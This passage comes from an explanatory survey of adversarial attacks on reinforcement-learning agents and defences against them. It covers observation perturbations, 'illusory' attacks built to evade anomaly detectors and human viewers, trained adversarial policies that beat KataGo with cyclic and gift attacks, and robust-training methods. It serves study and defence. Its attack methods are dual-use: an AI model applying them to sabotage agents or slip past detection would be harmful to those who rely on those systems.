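3. The agent acts, and the environment returns a new state and a reward $r$.
4. The program records $-r$ as the attacker's reward, and after a batch of such steps a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates the attacker's network.

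The same paper shows that such an attack can succeed even against an agent without a neural network. The agent moves around a grid with a goal worth +1 and traps worth −1, using a table that lists the best move for every cell. The attacker can only report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one, but this is enough to repeatedly drive the agent into a trap and keep it from the goal. The policy itself is vulnerable because it relies on knowing exactly where the agent is.

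SA-RL needs no gradients from the agent, so it counts as a black-box attack, but the attacker must run the agent for many episodes and see the true states and rewards. The main alternatives were two attacks from the 2020 paper. The maximal action difference attack (MAD) pushes the agent's action as far as possible from its usual one, whether or not that does harm. The robust Sarsa attack (RS) first estimates the agent's Q-values by watching it act, then looks for the false observation that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. On a two-legged walker whose usual return was 4,620, MAD reduced the return to 4,469 and RS reduced it to 914.

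### Planning in the space of actions

SA-RL becomes impractical when the observations are pictures, because the attacker's network has to learn a separate change for every pixel. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, got around this with PA-AD, which splits the work between two parts called the director and the actor. The director learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the agent's choice of action. The actor uses the agent's gradients to find a perturbation within the budget that pushes it that way. If the agent always takes its favourite action, the director simply names a target action $\hat{a}$ and the actor solves

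$$\max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \Big(\pi(\hat{a}|\tilde{s}) - \max_{a \neq \hat{a}} \pi(a|\tilde{s})\Big).$$

An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, so the director chooses among 18 options instead of setting 28,224 pixel values. Sun and colleagues proved that an ideal director with an ideal actor does as much harm as the best possible attack on the observations, because a false observation matters only through the action it causes. The drawback of PA-AD is that it is a white-box attack.

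The table gives the average scores of DQN agents over 1,000 episodes. The budget is in brightness levels out of 255, and "gradient sign" means the attack Huang and colleagues used on the agent's highest-rated action.

| Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Gradient sign | SA-RL | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 0.05 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.08 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
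| RoadRunner | 0.13 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.13 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.19 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Boxing | 0.26 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 94 | 19 |

SA-RL did about as little damage as random noise, although it trained for as many steps as PA-AD, so testing these agents only with SA-RL would have made them seem robust.

SA-RL does much better on simulated robots, where the observations are short lists of joint angles and speeds. The next table gives PPO agents' average returns over 50 episodes, with budgets in normalised units.

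| Robot | Numbers observed | Budget | No attack | Random noise | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

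RS typically makes these robots stop, which leaves them a small positive return. The negative returns under SA-RL come from robots that move away from the goal. PA-AD has its largest advantage on Ant, where the observation is longest. SA-RL was stronger on HalfCheetah, so the proof that PA-AD is optimal does not guarantee that training will find the optimum. Either attack gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return, and a better-trained attacker might push the return lower.

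### Attacks that stay plausible over time

An attacker limited only by a budget per step can report that a robot leans left at one moment and right at the next. Real disturbances rarely behave like that, and a monitor could learn to spot it. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore also limited how fast the perturbation $\delta_t$ may change:

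$$\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t\| \le \bar{\varepsilon}.$$

They usually set $\bar{\varepsilon}$ to a fifth of $\varepsilon$, so the attacker needs ten steps to swing from one extreme to the other. If $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is $2\varepsilon$ or more, the extra limit has no effect.

The extra limit made attacks stronger against an agent trained to resist ordinary attacks. The damage was greatest at a small $\bar{\varepsilon}$ and shrank as the limit loosened. Liang and colleagues suggest that a steady push in one direction unbalances a walking robot more than alternating pushes do, and that a smaller range of choices makes a good attack easier to find. The unrestricted attacker could also have used the steady push but had not learned to, so the agent's earlier test results had overstated its robustness.

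A smooth perturbation can still give itself away if the observations break the laws of motion. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limit how well any statistical test could detect the attack. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution over everything the agent sees and does in a normal episode, and $\rho_\nu$ the same distribution under attack $\nu$. The attacker minimises the agent's return subject to

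$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu) \le \eta.$$

If $\eta$ is 0, the two distributions are identical and no test on the agent's own observations can do better than guessing.

Their simplest example has two starting states, A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, and the agent has to choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the expected return from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees A two thirds of the time, so it can detect the attack after enough episodes. The undetectable attacker always reports B when the state is A, but reports A only half the time when the state is B. The agent then sees A a third of the time, as it would without an attack, and its expected return is 1/6.

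On longer tasks, a perfect illusory attack shows the agent a false starting state and then simulates how that state would respond to each of the agent's actions. The agent sees itself controlling a simulated pole or robot that obeys the normal physics, while the real one moves differently. The attacker needs an accurate model of the environment and complete control of the agent's observations.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested learned attacks with a small positive $\eta$ on four simulated control tasks. They gave the agent an anomaly detector tuned to raise false alarms in 3 per cent of cases, and it detected nearly all the conventional attacks but very few of the illusory ones. The conventional attacks did more damage when nobody acted on the alarms, so an attacker who uses illusory attacks to avoid detection does less harm than one whose conventional attacks are ignored. Ten people who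 watched videos of two of the tasks easily spotted the conventional attacks, but they flagged illusory attacks about as often as normal episodes. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between those two rates.

### Recent tests and robots that follow instructions

Studies of these attacks use different environments, budgets and measures, so agents are hard to compare. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, built a common test library and used it on a simulated moon lander and a simulated motorway. They averaged the return over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05 and expressed it as a share of the return without an attack. The table covers agents trained by DQN and by soft actor-critic (SAC), which suits continuous controls.

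| Agent | Gradient sign | PGD, ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lander, DQN | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Lander, SAC | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Motorway, DQN | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Motorway, SAC | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An average over attack budgets doesn't show how low the return falls in the worst case. If the SAC lander's return fell in a straight line as the budget grew, an average of 0.59 would mean that only 18 per cent of the return was left at the largest budget.

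Mohan and colleagues describe the motorway agents as largely robust, but the attacks were too weak to establish that. Each PGD step was a tenth of the budget, so the attack needed all ten steps to reach the limit and had none left for corrections. On the DQN lander, one large step did more damage than ten small ones, which Athalye and colleagues list as a sign of a faulty test. That isn't conclusive here, because both attacks are designed to change the agent's action rather than lower its return. A PPO agent on the motorway scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, including some defences that ruined the SAC agent's performance. The PPO agent may have learned to take the same action whatever it sees, in which case no observation attack could affect it. The benchmark did not include the SA-RL or PA-AD attacks.

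Many newer robots run vision-language-action models, which take camera pictures and a written instruction and output movements. The network is differentiable from the pictures to the movements, so gradient attacks apply to it as they do to an Atari agent. Developers train many of these models mainly to imitate demonstrations, so the attacker has no Q-values to show when a mistake would be serious. The attacker could still learn when to strike, as SA-RL does, from a reward for each failed task, but learning from pictures would be as slow as it was on Atari. The attacker can also change the instruction. It usually stays the same for the whole task, so one altered word affects every step, whereas a pixel perturbation must be recomputed for each frame. A limit on pixel changes doesn't apply to text, and a changed word may turn the instruction into a legitimate request for something else.

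### Could an attacker edit an agent's observations?

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker sits between the sensor and the agent's neural network, knows the true state, and can change every number before the agent acts. Someone who has broken into a robot's computer might manage this, but they could probably also send false commands to the motors, which is simpler and does more damage. Editing observations makes more sense when the sensor data comes from outside the robot, such as over a network link or from a satellite-navigation signal, or when the operator checks the commands but trusts the sensors.

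Such an attacker loses much of the precision that the experiments allow. Every budget in the Atari table is about a quarter of a brightness level or less, so an 8-bit video feed would round those perturbations away. The one-level attacks by Zhang and colleagues are more realistic in size, but they too change the small greyscale pictures that the network receives rather than the original screen. A simulator also waits while the attacker computes each perturbation. In real time, an Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame makes 15 decisions a second, which leaves about 67 milliseconds per perturbation. A single gradient step fits easily in that time, but an enchanting attack has to predict thousands of possible futures before each action.

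An attacker without access to the data could change the scene instead. Huang and colleagues suggest painting a road to confuse a car's lane-keeping. The paint can't change from frame to frame, so the attacker can't choose when to strike, and it has to work from many distances and in different light. But paint can change the pixels it covers by any amount, which gives the attacker a much larger perturbation budget. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite printed-patch attacks as evidence that large budgets are practical. A patch can't create a complete illusory world, however, and even a perfect illusion could be exposed by a second sensor that the attacker doesn't control, such as radar alongside a camera.

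The state-adversarial process is also useful when there is no attacker. If an engineer knows that a position sensor is never wrong by more than a metre, the worst-case return is a lower bound on what the agent will achieve with that sensor. This bound may be far too pessimistic, since ordinary errors aren't chosen to harm the agent. For unbiased errors, the results for random noise are a better guide. At the tested budgets, noise left the Pong score at 21 but reduced the Hopper robot's return by a third.

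## Can an opponent defeat a strong agent by its behaviour alone?

An opponent can defeat an agent by its behaviour alone, even if the agent plays far better than any human. An attacker can train the opponent against that particular agent, and the opponent wins by creating situations that the agent handles badly, often without playing well itself. The best-known target is the Go program KataGo. Its developer has trained it on known attacks, but new variants still beat the May 2024 version, the newest that researchers tested.

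### Training against a frozen victim

An attacker who controls the opponent can influence what the victim observes through the opponent's behaviour, but can't edit the victim's observations directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Policies* that this is a more realistic threat than direct editing. A driver can change what another car's camera records by moving their own car, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish.

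The victim's policy $\pi_v$ stays fixed, as it would if a developer tested a model and then froze it for release. As in SA-RL, the victim is then part of the attacker's environment, but here the attacker chooses moves instead of false observations. If $T$ gives the next state from both players' actions, the attacker faces

$$T_\alpha(s'|s,a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v|s)\,T(s'|s,a_\alpha,a_v),$$

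which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem for a single agent. To solve it, the attacker only needs a copy of the victim to play against.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit a Nash equilibrium policy through its behaviour alone. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, is a popular way to approximate such a policy. A successful adversarial policy shows that the victim's policy is not part of a Nash equilibrium, and gives a lower bound on how much a perfect opponent could gain.

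### Robots that win lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. They trained each adversary for only 20 million steps, with a reward at the end of each contest. In one contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. The ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of the time, while the adversary won 86 per cent. The adversary never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact.

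To find the cause, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a constant, typical starting position and changing nothing else.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% at most |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent's position, it did worse against an ordinary blocker, but the adversary could almost never beat it. The adversary must therefore have been winning by influencing the runner through its observations, rather than by getting in its way. This makes it an observation attack carried out with legal moves.

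In most contests, being unfamiliar was not enough for an opponent to defeat the agent. A limp robot and one that moved at random both won less than 1 per cent of the time in the blocking and sumo contests. In a penalty shootout, however, they won 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so some of the adversary's success there may not have needed a carefully chosen position.

The attack was also less reliable when the adversary had to stay upright. In humanoid sumo, where falling loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of matches, but against the other two the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. It did worse still in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer joint positions there, 15 instead of 24. But a four-legged robot is also harder to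 topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint positions.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary won by tripping the runner up. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) takes this as a sign that the runner had become meaningfully more robust.

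### The attack on KataGo

The robots played below human level, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a connected group of their opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then explores possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. With more than about 128 visits per move, KataGo is better than the best humans.

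The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights. Their adversary also used a tree search. When it is the adversary's turn at a position $x$ in the tree, the search follows the move to the position $c$ that maximises

$$\bar V(c) + k\,\hat\pi(c|x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions explored from $c$, and $\hat\pi$ is the probability that the adversary's network assigns to the move. $S$ counts visits, and the constant $k$ sets how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried. When it is KataGo's turn, the search samples a move from KataGo's network. Search in ordinary self-play would use the adversary's network for both players, which would be wrong here because KataGo plays differently.

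This search assumes KataGo plays without searching, so it underestimates KataGo. A more accurate version runs KataGo's search inside the adversary's, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. The adversary began with random weights and trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to later versions and then to versions that searched more. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

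The first adversary needed 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and left scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo then passed as if it had won, the adversary also passed, and the game ended. Under the computer rules used, KataGo scored nothing for areas that still contained the adversary's stones. A human might also pass in that position, because human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before scoring. But KataGo had trained under these computer rules, among others, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its settings for human scoring. When they stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost every game.

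They then repeated the attack on the patched program, using 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, and found the cyclic attack:

1. The adversary places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up in a loop.
2. The adversary gradually surrounds the loop from outside, while KataGo builds a large lead elsewhere.
3. The adversary closes the last gaps and captures the whole loop.

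KataGo usually has many chances to save the loop, for example by capturing the small group inside it. But its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the opponent captures the loop.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
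| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. Searching ten million visits takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, while the adversary used only 600 visits. More search helps. In ten positions where KataGo had made a mistake with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But the fully trained adversary set its traps further ahead. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

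The adversary ranked at about novice level on a public server after more than 2,300 games. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so its wins don't come from greater general strength.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 games out of 15 without computer help. The same researcher even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since beaten several other Go programs in the same way. The adversary itself transferred less well, beating Leela Zero in 6 per cent of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5 per cent without retraining, perhaps because its search still simulated KataGo's replies.

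Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. The difference broke the loop but barely affected the score, the safety of each group or the best next move. KataGo's evaluation still changed dramatically, which suggests that the loop causes the error.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022, at first as the starting point for 0.08 per cent of its self-play games. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94 per cent of games even without search, according to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new version, and the adversary then won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

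*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table compares the compute used for each attack with the compute used to train its victim, including any earlier networks that training started from.

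| Victim | Victim's visits | New attack | Attacker's compute as share of victim's | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Cyclic, new adversary | 5% | 81% |
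| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Cyclic, ninth-round adversary | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Cyclic, ninth-round adversary | 26% | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 467% | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture, so one of the adversary's dead groups survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks such forbidden moves.

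In the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo learned to beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last version still lost 42 per cent of its games to the ninth-round adversary at 65,536 visits. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' own summary, calls that amount of search "very superhuman". The defence did make attacks harder, as the new adversary in the table, which had no access to the intermediate versions, won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. But the defence also weakened KataGo. The final version lost 66 per cent of its games to the original when both used 4,096 visits.

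Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch by self-play to test a theory proposed by KataGo's developer. The theory was that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large loops. The transformer won two of three games against professionals but was still vulnerable to cyclic attacks, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. The 467 per cent in the table is high because the transformer had little training and the figure includes the training of the original adversary, which the attack built on. The additional training for the attack took less compute than training the transformer.

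### Is this an ordinary gap in training?

The attacks may show only that the training data had a gap. Large loops are rare in normal play, and any learned system may do badly in situations it has hardly practised. Some evidence supports this explanation. Gleave and colleagues found that the adversary produced activity inside the runner's network very unlike that in normal contests. In Go, a little practice was enough to stop any one fixed attack.

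But stronger play did not remove this weakness. KataGo had trained on about 57 million games and played far above human level when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Tseng and colleagues found that the transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as its play improved. This may be partly because the adversary had specialised in beating strong programs during training. Wang and colleagues suspect that an early, weak version of KataGo often escaped because it made unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead.

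KataGo's failure to generalise is stronger evidence that it lacks something besides practice. The cyclic attacks are so similar that a human who knows how to beat one almost certainly knows how to beat them all. KataGo practised against nine successive adversaries and still lost to a loop with a different group inside. It seems to have learned to handle particular loops without learning a general rule. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, one commenter suggested instead that the newer attacks delay the collapse so long that the network can't detect it in advance. KataGo's developer replied that two of these attacks still target cyclic groups. The two explanations are compatible, because an adversary could exploit the misjudged loop and also delay the capture.

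Wang and colleagues think it plausible that, with much more retraining of the defender, attacks would take too much computation to find. In the nine-round experiment, this retraining took 282 GPU-days, just over 1 per cent of the computation used to train the original KataGo, while finding the attacks took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because an agent that meets only opponents with the same weakness is unlikely to discover it. Testing this directly would require an equally strong Go program trained against more varied opponents.

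### Attacks by a bystander

An attacker who can't become the victim's opponent may still be able to add a bystander, an agent with no part in the victim's task. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains bystanders to make the victim fail. The attacker usually can't see the victim's reward, so they can't train the bystander on the negative of that reward. The method instead rewards the bystander for two visible signs of failure, damage to the victim and delay to its task. Because the bystander sees only part of the environment, a network with memory estimates the reward at each step from the sequence of partial observations.

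On four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, the bystanders cut the victims' win rate by 87 to 96 per cent. In a driving simulator, the reduction was 80 per cent on a motorway and 40 per cent at a junction. The estimated reward mattered in most settings. In a separate comparison on a map with eight soldiers, it cut the win rate by 80 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a conventional reward.

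A victim's success rate can fall without the victim making a mistake. A car that blocks the road will delay any driver, however good, and a bystander rewarded for causing delay may learn to block it. Gleave and colleagues kept to contests with a winner and a loser partly because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task such as driving. To separate mistakes from unavoidable failures, Tseng and colleagues suggest counting a failure against an agent only if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment, would consistently do much better. KataGo fails this test, since an amateur could save the loop. Testing the driving agents this way would require putting a human driver in the same traffic.

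## Do defences for reinforcement-learning agents hold up?

Defences for reinforcement-learning agents only partly hold up. Under the strongest known attacks, the best-defended simulated robots keep between a third and two thirds of their usual return, while undefended ones keep almost nothing or move backwards. Several defences protected agents much less once researchers tested them against learned attackers. The existing guarantees cover only single actions, short stretches of play or very small perturbations.

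### Penalising changes of action

Adversarial training, which developers use to defend classifiers, often makes reinforcement-learning agents worse when applied directly. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked half the training steps of a PPO agent for the Hopper robot, and its return without any attack fell from 3,168 to 174. A DQN agent trained with attacks on half its Pong frames scored only 10 without an attack and still got the worst possible score under one. One likely reason is that an agent collects its own training data. If attacks make a robot fall over early, it gets little practice at walking.

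Zhang and colleagues had shown that the loss of return is small if the attacker can barely change the agent's choice of action. Their defence therefore adds a penalty for such changes to the usual training loss. For a DQN agent (SA-DQN), the penalty is

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \max_{a \neq a^*} \big[Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\},$$

where $a^*$ is the agent's favourite action in the true state $s$, and $B(s)$ contains the false observations that the attacker may show. Training lowers the penalty until the favourite leads every other action by at least $c$ under every allowed perturbation.

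A robot's PPO policy draws its movements from a Gaussian with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$, so SA-PPO penalises the largest shift of the mean:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big).$$

A gradient search for the worst $\hat{s}$ can't start from $s$, because the gradient there is zero. Zhang and colleagues either add noise to the search or compute an upper bound on the maximum by bounding each nonlinear unit of the network with linear functions.

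SA-DQN kept a perfect score in Pong under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by at most one brightness level. On a humanoid robot, the bound-based SA-PPO raised the return under the strongest of five attacks from 884 to 4,690, and also improved the return without an attack. But the penalty can make an agent too rigid, and on HalfCheetah it roughly halved the return without an attack, from 7,117 to 3,632.

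An agent can remain vulnerable even if an attacker can hardly change its actions. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give the example of two routes home, one of which passes right beside a bomb. Both work equally well without an attack, but on the dangerous route a single small deviation is fatal.

### Training against a learned attacker

Zhang and colleagues proposed ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) in 2021 to teach the agent to avoid such routes. The SA-RL attacker learns to harm the current agent, then the agent learns to perform well against the current attacker, and the two steps repeat.

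Memory helps the agent here because a false reading may not fit what the agent has already seen and done. In the grid world with traps, a controller with eight internal states avoided almost all the harm from false positions. ATLA therefore works best with an LSTM, a network with memory.

On the four-legged Ant robot, ATLA with memory earned a return of 716 under the strongest of six attacks, compared with 2,511 for SA-PPO. Combining the two methods raised the return to 3,765. The Ant's observation contains many values, so an attacker can combine many small errors, and ATLA by itself doesn't directly limit how the network responds to them. A later version, PA-ATLA, trains the agent against the PA-AD attacker instead of SA-RL. Both versions need extra runs to train the attacker, which doubles the amount of training required, according to Liang and colleagues.

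### Training on bounds

Two other methods avoid training an attacker by calculating what one could do. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced RADIAL, which uses interval bound propagation to find the lowest and highest Q-value that each action can have within the budget. If the agent takes action $a$, and $d(y) = \max(0, Q(s,a) - Q(s,y))$ is how much worse action $y$ is, the extra loss for a DQN agent is

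$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y d(y)\,\max\big(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(y)\big)\Big],$$

where the bars mark the upper and lower bounds. Suppose $a$ is worth 10 but could appear to be worth as little as 7. An action worth 4 that could appear to be worth 8 adds $6 \times (8 - 7 + 3) = 24$ to the loss. An action worth 9.8 that could appear to be worth 12 adds only about 1, because taking it by mistake would do little harm. SA-DQN's penalty makes no such distinction.

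In RoadRunner, SA-DQN and RADIAL both scored about 45,000 without an attack. PGD with a budget of five brightness levels reduced SA-DQN's score to 3,350 and RADIAL's to 23,820. RADIAL also took half as long to train as SA-DQN.

Liang and colleagues' method, WocaR, uses bounds to look further ahead. It finds the set $A(s)$ of actions that an attacker might induce in each state, and trains a second network to estimate the worst-case value of each action:

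$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in A(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\big].$$

If the next state offers actions worth 10, 9 and −100, and the attacker can induce only the better two, the formula uses 9. If the attacker can also induce the worst one, it uses −100, and the agent learns to avoid that state. WocaR also penalises changes of action, more heavily in states where a mistake does serious harm.

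The bounds may include actions that no attacker could induce, so the exact solution of this equation is a lower bound on the worst-case value. The trained network only approximates that solution, so its estimates are not guaranteed to be lower bounds.

### What the guarantees cover

SA-DQN and RADIAL also use bounds to certify individual actions, meaning that no attack within a given budget can change them. With a budget of one brightness level, about 98 per cent of each agent's actions in BankHeist were certified. In RoadRunner the figure was 99 per cent for RADIAL and 60 per cent for SA-DQN. If every action in an episode is certified, the attacker can't affect that episode. But a rate of 99 per cent leaves ten uncertified actions in a thousand, and changing one of them can lead the agent to states that nobody has checked. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defense" because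 their method can't certify anything about unseen data.

Following every action that the bounds allow at each step gives a guaranteed minimum return. This works if the agent and the game are both deterministic, but two possible actions at each of 20 steps give more than a million sequences. The method was tested only on the first 80 frames of Freeway, with perturbation budgets of about 1 to 1.5 brightness levels. A faster version follows only the possible action with the lowest estimated value. It gives no guarantee, and at budgets of 1.3 and 1.4 levels it overestimated the minimum return in 3 of 40 episodes.

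Randomised smoothing can cover a whole episode. Kumar and others adapted it to agents as policy smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation. If the agent reaches a certain return with probability $p$ without an attack, it still does so with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

when all the attacker's perturbations together have an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $B$. CROP, a related method by Wu and others, can certify individual actions as well as returns.

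The guarantee weakens as the attack gets longer, because $B$ grows with the number of attacked frames. Changing every pixel of one 84-by-84 frame by one brightness level gives a norm of 0.33, and doing so for $T$ frames gives $0.33\sqrt{T}$. With $p = 0.99$ and heavy noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, the guaranteed probability is 60 per cent after 10 attacked frames, 17 per cent after 25, and practically zero after 100. An Atari agent makes 25 decisions in less than two seconds. The guarantee is therefore useful only against an attacker who interferes rarely or very slightly.

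### What learned attacks revealed

For most agents, then, the evidence of robustness still comes from attacks, and the choice of attack matters a great deal. In BankHeist, with a budget of three brightness levels, Liang and colleagues compared the gradient sign method with PA-AD:

| Agent | No attack | Gradient sign | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DQN | 1,308 | 119 | 102 |
| SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,024 | 489 |
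| RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 928 | 508 |
| WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,045 | 754 |

Except in Pong, SA-DQN's score dropped the most when the learned attack replaced the gradient-sign attack. In Pong, RADIAL's score dropped the most, from 19.5 to 13.2, while SA-DQN's fell from 20.6 to 18.7.

The losses were larger on the Ant robot. In tests by the developers of PA-AD, SA-PPO had a return of 4,662 under the MAD attack, 2,511 under SA-RL and −1,296 under PA-AD. Under the same attacks, the combination of ATLA, memory and the SA penalty had returns of 5,240, 3,765 and 220, respectively. It had trained against SA-RL, so it may have learned to resist that attacker in particular. PA-ATLA had a return of 2,986 under PA-AD, but it had trained against that attacker, and a different one might do more damage.

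### Must a robust agent perform worse?

Robust training often lowers the return an agent earns when it isn't under attack. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) argue that the cause is the training process, not a conflict between high return and robustness. In theory, one policy can be optimal both with and without an attack if no allowed perturbation changes which action is best. Gradient training doesn't reliably find that policy, because it improves a policy in small steps and stops where no small step helps.

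In one study, training against the strongest attacker found raised the worst return under attack, compared with ordinary PPO, from −3,107 to 1,648 on Ant and from −213 to 1,079 on HalfCheetah. But it lowered the return without an attack by 32 per cent on Hopper, 56 per cent on Walker, 68 per cent on Ant and 72 per cent on HalfCheetah.

One proposed explanation is that a strong attacker makes the policies between two good ones perform badly, so training cannot move from one to the other. Suppose a robot can resist attacks either by shuffling or by using a fast, stable gait, but falls over under attack with any gait in between. An agent that has learned to shuffle then scores worse after any small change, so it never reaches the better gait. Even in a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended up in a poor solution of this kind.

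The proposed remedy, BARPO, trains against a weaker attacker. The agent maximises its return while the attacker picks the false observation

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big),$$

which changes the agent's action probabilities most, whether or not the change does harm. This is the same aim as the MAD attack. SA-PPO penalises these changes directly, whereas BARPO lets the actions change as long as the return stays high.

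Compared with training against the strongest attacker, BARPO raised the return without an attack by 75 to 156 per cent and the worst return under attack by 4 to 209 per cent. The full version, BAR-PPO, also mixes in the ordinary PPO objective. Adding that objective to the strongest-attacker method gave similar returns without an attack, but on HalfCheetah and Ant its worst return under attack was less than half of BAR-PPO's. The gain therefore comes at least partly from the choice of attacker.

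The theory depends on its assumption about perturbations, because the conflict is real if an attacker can make two states that need different actions look alike. In practice, the conflict shrank but did not disappear, since BAR-PPO still lost 34 to 64 per cent of its return under the worst attack.

### Comparing the defences

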